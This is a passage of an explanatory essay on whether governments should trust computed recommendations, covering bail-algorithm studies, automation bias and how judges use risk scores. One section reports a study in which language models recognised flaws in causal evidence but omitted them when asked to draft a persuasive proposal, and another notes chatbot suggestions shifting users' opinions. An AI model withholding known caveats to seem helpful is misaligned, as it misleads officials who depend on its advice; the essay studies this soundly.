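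Safeguards also change what people accept. Pickering and colleagues describe a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues (2023) that varied several features of an AI service at once to see which affected people's choices. Support was higher for services with high accuracy, transparency and an accessible way to appeal, and lower when private companies were involved. These features had more influence than demographic traits alone.

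### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have studied how people use a computer's advice as well as what they think of it. Their two best-known results seem to contradict each other.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people would rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example when predicting how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants chose which forecasts would determine their bonus, and some watched the model perform before choosing. Those who had watched it were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. On the business school task, human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, so many participants gave up money by avoiding it. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both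 make mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received a piece of advice, and could then revise the estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

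People who guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph then moved their guesses, on average, 45% of the way toward an algorithm's advice and 30% of the way toward advice from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was advised 170 would move to 159 if the advice came from the algorithm and to 156 if it came from people.

The two designs differ in ways that probably explain the results. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after watching it make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues gave people advice without showing them how accurate it had been. Logg's participants also kept control of the final number, while Dietvorst's had to commit to one forecaster or the other. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that only about a third of participants chose a model whose forecasts they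 could not change, but about three-quarters chose it when they could adjust the forecasts slightly.

Both sets of experiments used small, quick tasks with a correct answer, so they are weak evidence about public policy. If the pattern did carry over, people would lose some trust in a benefits agency's risk score each time claimants or newspapers found a mistake. Their trust in a system that advises a cabinet on tax reform might last longer, because its advice is so hard to test.

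### Why officials turn to numbers

A society could also come to accept computed answers because officials need them, whatever the public thinks. The historian Theodore Porter made the classic case for this in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", and argued that officials adopt strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement and are powerful enough to challenge them. An official who decides by experience can be accused of favouring her friends, but if she follows a published formula, she can reply that anyone else would have reached the same number.

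His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams and flood defences. In the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress required that the benefits of a flood control project, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed its costs. At first the Corps had considerable freedom in calculating the benefits. It then faced opponents who had the resources to contest its figures, including railways and electricity companies that stood to lose business, and rival federal agencies that wanted to build their own projects. The Corps could no longer defend a dam by appealing to its engineers' experience. Over the following decades the agencies argued about what to count and how, and their methods became more uniform and detailed.

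Porter's comparisons strengthen the argument. French state engineers in the nineteenth century also knew how to calculate the costs and benefits of a canal or railway, but they belonged to a prestigious and secure elite and could rely more openly on their own judgement. Leading British actuaries told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed rule could replace the judgement of a skilled professional. In Porter's account, rigid calculation spread because experts were too weak to keep their discretion, not simply because it was more accurate or because they preferred it.

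This fits some uses of AI fairly well. A caseworker accused of targeting particular families can point to a risk score, and Albania's promise that Diella would make tenders free of corruption was aimed at a public that suspected its officials. But the formulas Porter describes protected officials because their opponents could check the arithmetic. A rival agency could recalculate the Corps' figures for a dam. A language model can also make a decision look impersonal, but nobody can recalculate its answer by hand, and the answer may change when an official rewords the question.

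### What the thesis leaves unexplained

Porter's thesis better explains why officials would offer computed answers than why citizens would accept them. Only 32% of Americans in YouGov's poll trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, while 47% trusted it to provide accurate information. The first figure is lower than one would expect if people turned to AI for protection from biased officials. Unlike the Corps' formulas, the chatbots that Global Dialogues participants trusted also adapt to each user, and they seem to appeal to people because they are helpful and attentive.

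Survey evidence from the OECD, Britain and Japan suggests that citizens with little faith in their government also find its computers less convincing. Porter could fairly reply that the Corps was trying to satisfy Congress and its rivals, not the average voter. A score that the public dislikes may still protect an agency in an audit. But if so, low public trust in officials is not by itself a reason to expect the public to welcome AI.

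People may also judge AI partly by the politicians they associate with it. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The White House had passed from Democrats to Republicans in between, which may partly explain the reversal, though the survey cannot show that it did. If people trusted AI because it seemed impersonal, their trust should not depend on which party holds the presidency.

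The United Arab Emirates is harder to explain with the thesis that weak officials adopt computed decisions to protect themselves. Its leaders face no opposition that could take away their discretion, yet they have announced one of the world's most ambitious plans for government AI, citing speed and productivity. Strong officials can also adopt computed decisions to get more work done or to control the officials below them.

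Familiarity has not yet produced much trust either. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. Computed answers could still gain authority in government without public trust, because a claimant who distrusts a benefits agency's system still has to apply to that agency, whereas someone who stops trusting a chatbot can stop using it.

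## Are computed recommendations better than human judgement in public decisions?

The case for giving computed recommendations authority in government depends partly on whether they are better than the human judgements they would replace. Most of the evidence favours statistical methods for predictions about individual people, but researchers have tested only parts of the task of choosing between policies. A full test would need an agreed measure of success, which governments seldom have.

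### Statistical and expert prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what a person will do. In the clinical method, an expert considers interviews, test results and life history and forms an overall judgement. In the mechanical method, someone enters the data into an equation or a table, which always gives the same answer for the same data. Meehl reviewed the available studies and found little sign that the experts predicted better.

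Later reviews of many more studies supported his conclusion. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies and concluded that the mechanical method is "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that, in studies of human health and behaviour, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The advantage is therefore usually modest, and in more than half of the studies the expert came close or did better.

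Where computed recommendations do better than human judgement, one likely reason is that people gather information well but are worse at combining several pieces of it into one judgement. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that combining can vary between officials, using 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, where magistrates decide whether an arrested person must pay to leave jail before trial. In similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, close to a coin toss. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

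An equation would treat such cases alike, but it might treat them all wrongly, and the researchers did not measure which magistrates were right. They also found limits in the data an equation would use. Some rulings did not fit any simple rule that matched the magistrate's other decisions. The researchers read the files for a sample of these rulings, and in every case they found an error in the records, charges from outside the county, or details the magistrate had heard that were missing from the database.

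The result of a comparison can also depend on how researchers run it. An experiment by Dressel and Farid found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same result under similar conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, but algorithms beat people on the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially large when participants did not find out after each prediction whether it was correct. Officials usually don't get such immediate feedback either, since a judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did, or may never learn it.

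### The problem of selective outcomes

Bail is the public decision researchers have studied most closely in this way, but it presents a difficulty that laboratory tests avoid. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether he would have come to court if released. So if an algorithm would have released him, researchers have no outcome against which to score its recommendation.

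Researchers cannot solve this by looking only at the people judges released. Suppose two men have identical records, and the judge releases the first because his sister came to the hearing and offered him a room. If he then behaves well, that is weak evidence that the second man, who had nowhere to go, would have done the same. The two men would look identical in a database of criminal records alone.

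Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with the problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges in New York City, which meant that lenient and strict judges faced similar defendants on average. The researchers started with the people lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and used a machine-learning model to pick which of them a stricter judge should also have jailed, starting with the riskiest. By this method, the stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48% as many extra people, or a 76% larger reduction while jailing the same number.

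The researchers also calculated what would happen if the model ranked every case afresh, including those of people whom the judges had jailed, though they could give only ranges. At the judges' jailing rate, the model would have cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7%. If crime stayed the same, it would have cut the jailing rate by 18.5% to 41.9%. The model would have done better than the judges even at the bottom of each range, which uses the assumption least favourable to it, that every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

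This is probably the strongest single result in favour of computed recommendations in government, but it has two limits. According to Manchanda and colleagues' summary, the model predicted failure to appear in court, while a judge may worry more about violence. The gains are also simulated and assume a court follows the model in every case. In practice judges see the recommendation and then decide, so a court also needs to know whether judges make better decisions than the model when they overrule it.

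### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this question in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to give its judges a pretrial risk score. They count a release as an error if the defendant then misses court or is arrested for a new crime. By law, the city's judges may consider only the risk of such misconduct, so this is a reasonable measure of their work.

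The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit misconduct. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated lowest risk would have done so, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. Leniency cannot explain the difference, because both would have released 80 people.

To find the second number, the researchers had to estimate how people whom the judge detained would have behaved if released. They again relied on nearly random assignment. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. The researchers plotted misconduct against the share released and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release them all. They repeated this for each score they needed. The method depends on extending a line beyond the data, but they got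 similar results when they drew the line in other ways.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15% of the usual rate. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version on the *Review of Economic Studies* website.

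The good and bad judges used the information in the score in much the same way and overrode it about equally often, but they differed in how they handled facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases.

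This favours following the algorithm in most cases, but it counts against removing the judge altogether, since the best judges using the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone. A court would find it hard to identify these judges, because their experience and politics were similar to their colleagues'. The only notable difference in their backgrounds was that far fewer had worked in law enforcement.

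### The randomised trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a less favourable picture of computed recommendations. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. In the trial, the judge received the PSA only at randomly chosen hearings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

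They counted two kinds of error: releasing without cash bail someone who then misbehaves, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second kind can't be observed, for the reason already described, but random assignment still makes it possible to compare the two groups. An example with invented numbers shows how.

| Out of 100 hearings | Judge alone | Judge with the PSA |
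|---|---|---|
| Released without bail and behaved well | 60 | 62 |
| Released without bail and misbehaved | 15 | 13 |
| Had to pay bail | 25 | 25 |

Nobody knows how many people in each group would have behaved well if the judge had released them all, but because the groups were formed at random, the number should be about the same in both. Suppose it is 70. The judge alone then wrongly required bail from 70 − 60 = 10 people and wrongly released 15, for a total of 25 errors. With the PSA, the judge wrongly required bail from 70 − 62 = 8 and wrongly released 13, for a total of 21. If the unknown number is 80, the totals are 35 and 31. The difference is 4 in either case, so researchers can measure it without knowing the totals.

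In the real data, the judge's overall error rate did not change when the PSA was available. The trial had no hearings at which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had. They could do this because the only relevant outcomes they lacked were those of people whom the PSA would have released but the judge did not. For missing court and new violent crime, the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge had seen it. It tended to recommend bail for more people who would have behaved well than the judge did.

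The researchers also tested how a language model would do in the judge's place, and it too made more errors than the judge. Their paper dates from October 2024, so this result does not cover the models that officials have begun to consult since then.

### Why the two bail studies differ

| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release or detain | Release on a promise, or require cash bail |
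| Source of comparison | Nearly random assignment of judges | Random choice of hearings at which the judge saw the PSA |
| What counts as an error | Misconduct by a released defendant, at an equal release rate | Release of someone who misbehaves, or bail for someone who would not have |
| Result | 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it | The PSA does not improve the judge's decisions, and does worse alone |

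The studies differ most in what they hold constant. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as the judge did, so they tested only which was better at identifying risky defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations as the county had set them, which were stricter than the judge's decisions. At hearings without the PSA, the judge required cash bail from about 25% of people, while the PSA would have recommended it for about 36%.

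That strictness alone could produce more errors. Suppose the formula recommends bail for everyone with a 30% risk of missing court. Seven in ten would have appeared without it, so the trial counts most of these recommendations as errors. An overall error rate counts both kinds of error equally, so requiring bail lowers it only for people whose risk is above 50%. A county that considers a missed crime worse than an unnecessary bail payment will set a lower threshold, and its tool will look inaccurate by this measure even if it ranks people by risk very well.

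Both results could therefore be true of the same court. An algorithm may rank defendants better than most judges and still make more errors than they do at the threshold officials have chosen. The studies cannot confirm this explanation, because they concern different tools and judges. Dane County's judges may also happen to have been as good as the best 10% in the other city.

The finding that the PSA did not help the judge does not show whether its recommendations were good or bad. The judge agreed with its recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 75% after seeing it, so the PSA had little chance to change the outcome. Why judges follow or ignore such advice is a separate question about their behaviour.

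Human discretion may also be worth more when the official's job includes talking to the person and choosing how to help. At Georgia State University, advisers used a risk score to find struggling students and then met them in person. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in two out of three of their actions. The advisers' notes mention money trouble, career plans and family circumstances. The estimate is suggestive, because expert decisions must pass the statistical test used but other decisions might pass it too. Still, a benefits caseworker who telephones a claimant is more like these advisers than like a judge with a crowded docket.

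### From single cases to policies

These studies all concern decisions about individuals. Computers could be useful for policy in other ways, such as forecasting events, predicting the effects of an intervention, or simulating how a population would respond. Researchers have begun to test each of these uses separately.

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020) describes a setting in which statistical models and people forecast events about equally well. The people who could best tell when a model would help also tended to make the most accurate forecasts themselves. But these models predate current language models, so the result does not show how well the newer ones forecast.

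Even an excellent forecaster of events may be of limited use to a minister, who may want to know whether evictions will rise next year but also needs to know whether more generous rent support would reduce them. Researchers can test predictions about cause and effect by collecting them before anyone sees an experiment's result. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, cite research in which language models sometimes predicted such effects better than human forecasters. They add that the models are better suited to predicting averages than the behaviour of particular groups in particular settings, especially marginalised groups. This is a serious limitation for rent support, which mostly goes to such groups.

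None of this work compares the outcomes of policies chosen by an AI system with the outcomes of policies chosen by ministers. A convincing test would need many comparable decisions and years of follow-up.

### Language models that drop their caution

A policy adviser also has to recognise when the evidence cannot support a recommendation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using six scenarios in which two things occur together but the data do not show that one causes the other. In one, companies that adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they may also have been larger or in different industries.

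Okumura gave each scenario to four models from the first half of 2026: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two versions of the prompt gave the same figures. One asked for an academic examination of causal relationships, and the other asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a difference between the companies, but a general remark about being careful was not enough.

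Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of responses to the academic prompt were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of responses to the practical prompt. Nearly all of the cautious responses to the practical prompt came from the one scenario that asked openly how the company should judge the matter. In the other five, which asked for a proposal or a way to explain one, only 1 response in 200 was cautious.

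When Okumura then asked each model to reconsider its judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 71.4% and 100% of the responses that had lacked caution included it, depending on the model. The models could evidently identify the weaknesses in the evidence but did not mention them when asked for a plan.

Suppose a ministry official has figures showing that districts with rent advice offices have fewer evictions, and she asks a chatbot to draft the case for opening more offices. Those districts may have fewer evictions simply because they are richer. If the chatbot behaves as these models did, it will write a persuasive draft without mentioning that possibility, though it would have mentioned it if she had asked whether the figures proved that the offices work.

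However, the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of context. The academic prompt included a question about causes and the practical one did not, which partly explains why the responses differed. The experiment also had no human comparison, and a consultant may leave out doubts too when a client asks for slides. The scenarios were about companies adopting AI, not public policy, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response, including its own, although Okumura also scored 50 of them and agreed with it 90% of the time. Models released since then may behave differently.

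Even if the effect is smaller than it looks, an official who wants honest advice should still ask separately what the evidence shows before asking for a proposal. Okumura suggests that organisations give the two tasks to separate AI systems, but he has not tested whether that works.

### Simulated populations

Some researchers hope to test policies on simulated people, each played by a language model. A city might simulate an evacuation to find out where a crowd would get stuck. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, warn that the same tool could help someone plan an attack on the crowd. They also doubt that anyone can properly validate such simulations. A simulation compares what would happen under several policies, but the government adopts only one, so no one can observe the results of the others. This is the problem of selective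 outcomes again, but here researchers don't have thousands of similar cases and randomly assigned judges to help solve it.

They propose three conditions for using simulations in policy:

- Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings.
- The people whom a simulation represents should help to design and check it.
- The official record should show who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice, someone independent should validate it, and the people affected should have a way to challenge it.

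The first condition is based on a worry about data. If an agency investigated one neighbourhood more than others for twenty years, its records will contain more fraud from that neighbourhood, and a simulation that matches the records will reproduce the pattern. Luo and colleagues add that once a result is in the policy record, it can become the baseline for later models, even if everyone considers it provisional.

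A minister could object that these conditions are stricter than any she applies to her own intuition, which nobody has validated either. Governments have long used simulations in transport and public health, and a roughly accurate one may be better than a guess. Luo and colleagues also want any divergence between a simulation and a community's own account to count as a failure of the simulation. That seems too strict, because people can misjudge how their neighbours would react to a new rule. But Luo and colleagues are right that residents may notice false assumptions that a technical reviewer would miss. The case for independent validation is even stronger, because an agency that has already chosen its policy has reason to prefer a simulation that supports it.

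### Better by what measure?

Even a perfectly validated simulation would not show which policy is best. In the bail studies, the law defined the judges' aim, so researchers could compare decisions by counting misconduct. But a government choosing a rent policy has several aims, and nobody has settled their relative importance.

Suppose a reliable model predicts the effects of three schemes. Scheme A would prevent 1,000 evictions a year and cost 40 million, scheme B would prevent 700 and cost 20 million, and scheme C would prevent 600 and cost 25 million. We can conclude from these predictions that C is worse than B, since it costs more and prevents fewer evictions, but not whether A is better than B, because that depends on whether preventing 300 more evictions is worth another 20 million. Even ranking B above C assumes that only evictions and cost matter. If C is the only scheme that reaches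 rural tenants, someone may reasonably prefer it.

Barnett and colleagues show how much such weights can matter. They wanted to find good combinations of measures against harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. For that harm alone they had 31 possible measures, which make just over 2 billion combinations. A computer searched for combinations that scored well on this formula:

Score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

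A language model estimated how much less harmful a scenario would seem with the measures in place, the researchers rated the costs, and members of the public rated how much they wanted each measure. When the search weighted harm reduction, cost and public preference equally, it selected only a few cheap and popular measures. When the researchers put more weight on reducing harm, it selected many more. The model estimated perceived harm, so its estimates don't show what any measure would actually achieve. The researchers say that policymakers should interpret the results.

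Some comparisons don't depend on taste. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* describes a study of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. He found that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, the expected-value rule that the two officials applied to the rent claim. Roughly, no sensible and stable set of weights, combined with accurate predictions, would explain those decisions. A critic can therefore show that some decisions are mistaken without first settling how bad it is to jail an innocent person. The same reasoning rules out scheme C when only cost and evictions count.

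Ministers could choose the weights and leave the rest to the computer, which would work fairly well for a narrow choice, such as where to put ten new rent advice offices. It would work less well for larger choices, because ministers often discover what they care about by arguing over particular options, and a coalition may agree on a scheme because its parties never had to agree on the reasons. The next government may also judge the results by different weights. Ministers can test the computer's predictions more directly than its recommendations. They could have it estimate the evictions and costs of each new local scheme before it starts, ask the ministry's own economists to do the same, and compare both sets of estimates with the results.

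## What do officials do when a computer advises them?

Officials sometimes follow a computed recommendation when it is wrong and sometimes ignore it when it is right. In Dane County, one judge's decisions hardly changed when a risk assessment was available. In Kentucky, bail judges became noticeably more lenient after the state told them what to do with a risk score they already had. Nearly all of this evidence concerns decisions about individuals rather than ministers' choices of policy.

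Advice can change a decision in three ways. Suppose the caseworker with the rent claim sees a score of 82 and the word "investigate". The score may inform her, if it makes her think the claim is more likely to be wrong. It may save her effort, because she can act on it without reading the bank statements. It may also shift blame, because if the investigation turns out to be groundless, she can say the system recommended it.

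An observer who sees only that she opened the investigation cannot tell which of these happened. But a caseworker who uses the score as information will probably follow it less once she learns that it is often wrong, while one who uses it to save time or avoid blame may follow it as much as before. Researchers have therefore looked for situations where they can tell the three apart.

### Advice as information

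Kentucky's bail system is an example of the first of these. From March 2011 to June 2013, court officers scored arrested people from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history. An officer then telephoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the person had to post money to leave jail. The officer told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

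A defendant with 5 points is very similar to one with 6, but the judge hears "low" risk for the first and "moderate" for the second. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that scoring just below this cutoff made release without money bail about 10 percentage points more likely. The state recommended the same treatment for both groups at the time, so the label itself seems to have influenced the judges. They were using the score as information, although the labels exaggerated the difference between similar defendants.

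Someone who treats advice as information should also care how confident the adviser is. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested this on cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and on the general public. Participants could change their judgements after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst, with high or low stated confidence. The cadets responded to the confidence level but hardly at all to the source, switching 6.5% of the time with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. Members of the public switched more often in every condition, and neither confidence nor source significantly affected how often they did so. The cadets' training about automation may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

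### Saving effort

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output while discounting evidence against it. Because of it, a caseworker may investigate a sound claim when the system flags a discrepancy, even though the file explains it, or miss an obvious error because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI, describes both kinds of mistake among people using older automated systems in aviation and monitoring work. It also finds growing evidence of automation bias in work with newer AI tools.

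In one experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong, that were presented as coming from an AI system. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The first result suggests that people sometimes leave an error in place because fixing it is more work.

Busy people are especially likely to skip such checks. Okumura cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covers aviation, medicine and the military. It explains automation bias as a problem of limited attention that gets worse when people have a lot to think about. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. The Emirati goal of having each employee do the work of ten could create these conditions.

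Language models can save an official more work than a risk score can, because they also write the reasons and the letter. Okumura argues that their fluent explanations make the advice more credible. Bengio and colleagues describe another experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their opinions moved towards the views it suggested. An official who asks for a first draft to save time might similarly come to agree with it. There is still little direct evidence of how serving officials respond to such drafts.

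### Shifting blame

The only mistakes the public sees a judge make are releases, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved. This gives judges a reason to be stricter than the risk alone would justify. A computer's recommendation to be lenient may weaken that reason by giving judges something else to blame if a release goes wrong.

Albright models the judge's choice as a comparison of two expected costs, both to the judge's reputation. The judge requires money if

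chance of detention if money is required × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct if released without money × cost of being blamed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge estimates a defendant's risk of misconduct at 20% and counts being blamed for it as a loss of 10 points. Releasing him then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If there is a 50% chance that he can't pay money bail, and she counts detaining him as a loss of 3 points, requiring bail has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, so she requires it. If the state then recommends release, and this reduces the loss from blame to 6 points, the expected loss from releasing him falls to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. The judge now releases him, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

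A change in Kentucky law created a natural experiment, giving researchers groups to compare. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring method stayed the same. If recommendations only inform judges, the law should not have changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level.

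Albright examined about 131,000 cases. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. This is an increase of about 50%, the same figure given in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article based on an earlier draft. It probably exaggerates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required the telephone call to include the risk level, which some judges may not have been hearing before.

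To isolate the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk.

| | Extra chance of release without money just below the line |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 percentage points |
| After the law | 12.7 percentage points |
| Difference | 6.2 percentage points |

Defendants just below the line already had an advantage before the law, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of these defendants had a felony conviction. The law added 6.2 points to that advantage. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and allowing for the other 20% gives an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only about 16% of defendants just above the line were released without money bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the line.

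A second check looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge could tell they were low risk without a score. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%, so the score probably didn't cause the rise by giving judges new information.

Saving effort does not explain the change very well either, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the telephone. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". But the study did not measure blame, and judges may have followed the recommendation partly out of respect for the law. In the abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's website, Albright claims more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". Either way, the judges were deferring to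 the legislature's policy as well as to the risk score.

### Elections and political cover

The same fear of blame can make judges more willing to follow harsh advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

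The pattern fits the blame explanation, because a judge who releases someone the algorithm has rated dangerous gives an opponent an easy line of attack. It does not show that elections make judges trust algorithms more, because judges may become stricter before a vote and so agree more often with any recommendation to detain. If they were deferring more to the algorithm, they should also agree more often when it recommends release.

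In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to help sentence sex offenders. A high score could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, yet judges used prison less often and gave shorter sentences on average. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, suggest that a low score may have acted as a "political shield" for judges who wanted to be lenient. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. Another possible explanation is that the scores convinced judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

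### Computers and human experts

People who follow bad advice from a computer might follow the same advice from a human expert just as readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. The researchers concluded that they had found no evidence of automation bias.

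This is consistent with the evidence that people leave AI errors uncorrected when fixing them takes work. The Dutch researchers tested whether people give a computer more weight than a person, and people could give it no more weight and still rely too much on both. Their participants also had the conflicting evidence in front of them, while a caseworker with ninety files has to look for it. Together with the results for the West Point cadets, the experiments suggest that officials don't trust advice more because it comes from a computer. They may still over-rely on computers in practice, because a computer can give advice on every file and a human expert cannot.

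The Dutch researchers also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow a recommendation more readily when it matches what one already believes. In the second experiment they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

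Studies of real decisions give mixed results too. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. They found no evidence that the tool increased racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes similar evidence from Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

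One study looked at child-welfare workers in Allegheny County who decided which reports to investigate. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9% when workers used their own judgement alongside the algorithm, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. Letting officials override a system may therefore add or remove bias. Records of overrides can't show that stereotypes caused them, because judges and caseworkers also know things that the database leaves out.

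### Advice that officials ignore

Virginia also gave judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders, to help them keep low-risk people out of jail or prison. The recommendations had some influence. Offenders whose scores just qualified them for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that they detected neither a gain in public safety nor a fall in incarceration.

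Stevenson and Doleac trace much of this to the treatment of young people. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young defendants high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. After the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It rose by 15 percentage points in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation. Many of the judges who ignored the tool may have understood the risk but disagreed that risk alone should decide the sentence.

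Admissions officers at a selective American university ignored scores the most completely. Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted admission about equally well overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, they chose at random which model's score the officers saw. On average, applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of their two scores, even when the two models disagreed widely.

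Changing the score made little difference to the officers' decisions in the experiment. But every applicant had a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the officers would have decided the same way without one. The university also made the scores easy to ignore. It gave officers a number from 1 to 10 without a recommended action, and no applicant advanced or failed on the score alone. The officers also had essays and letters to read.

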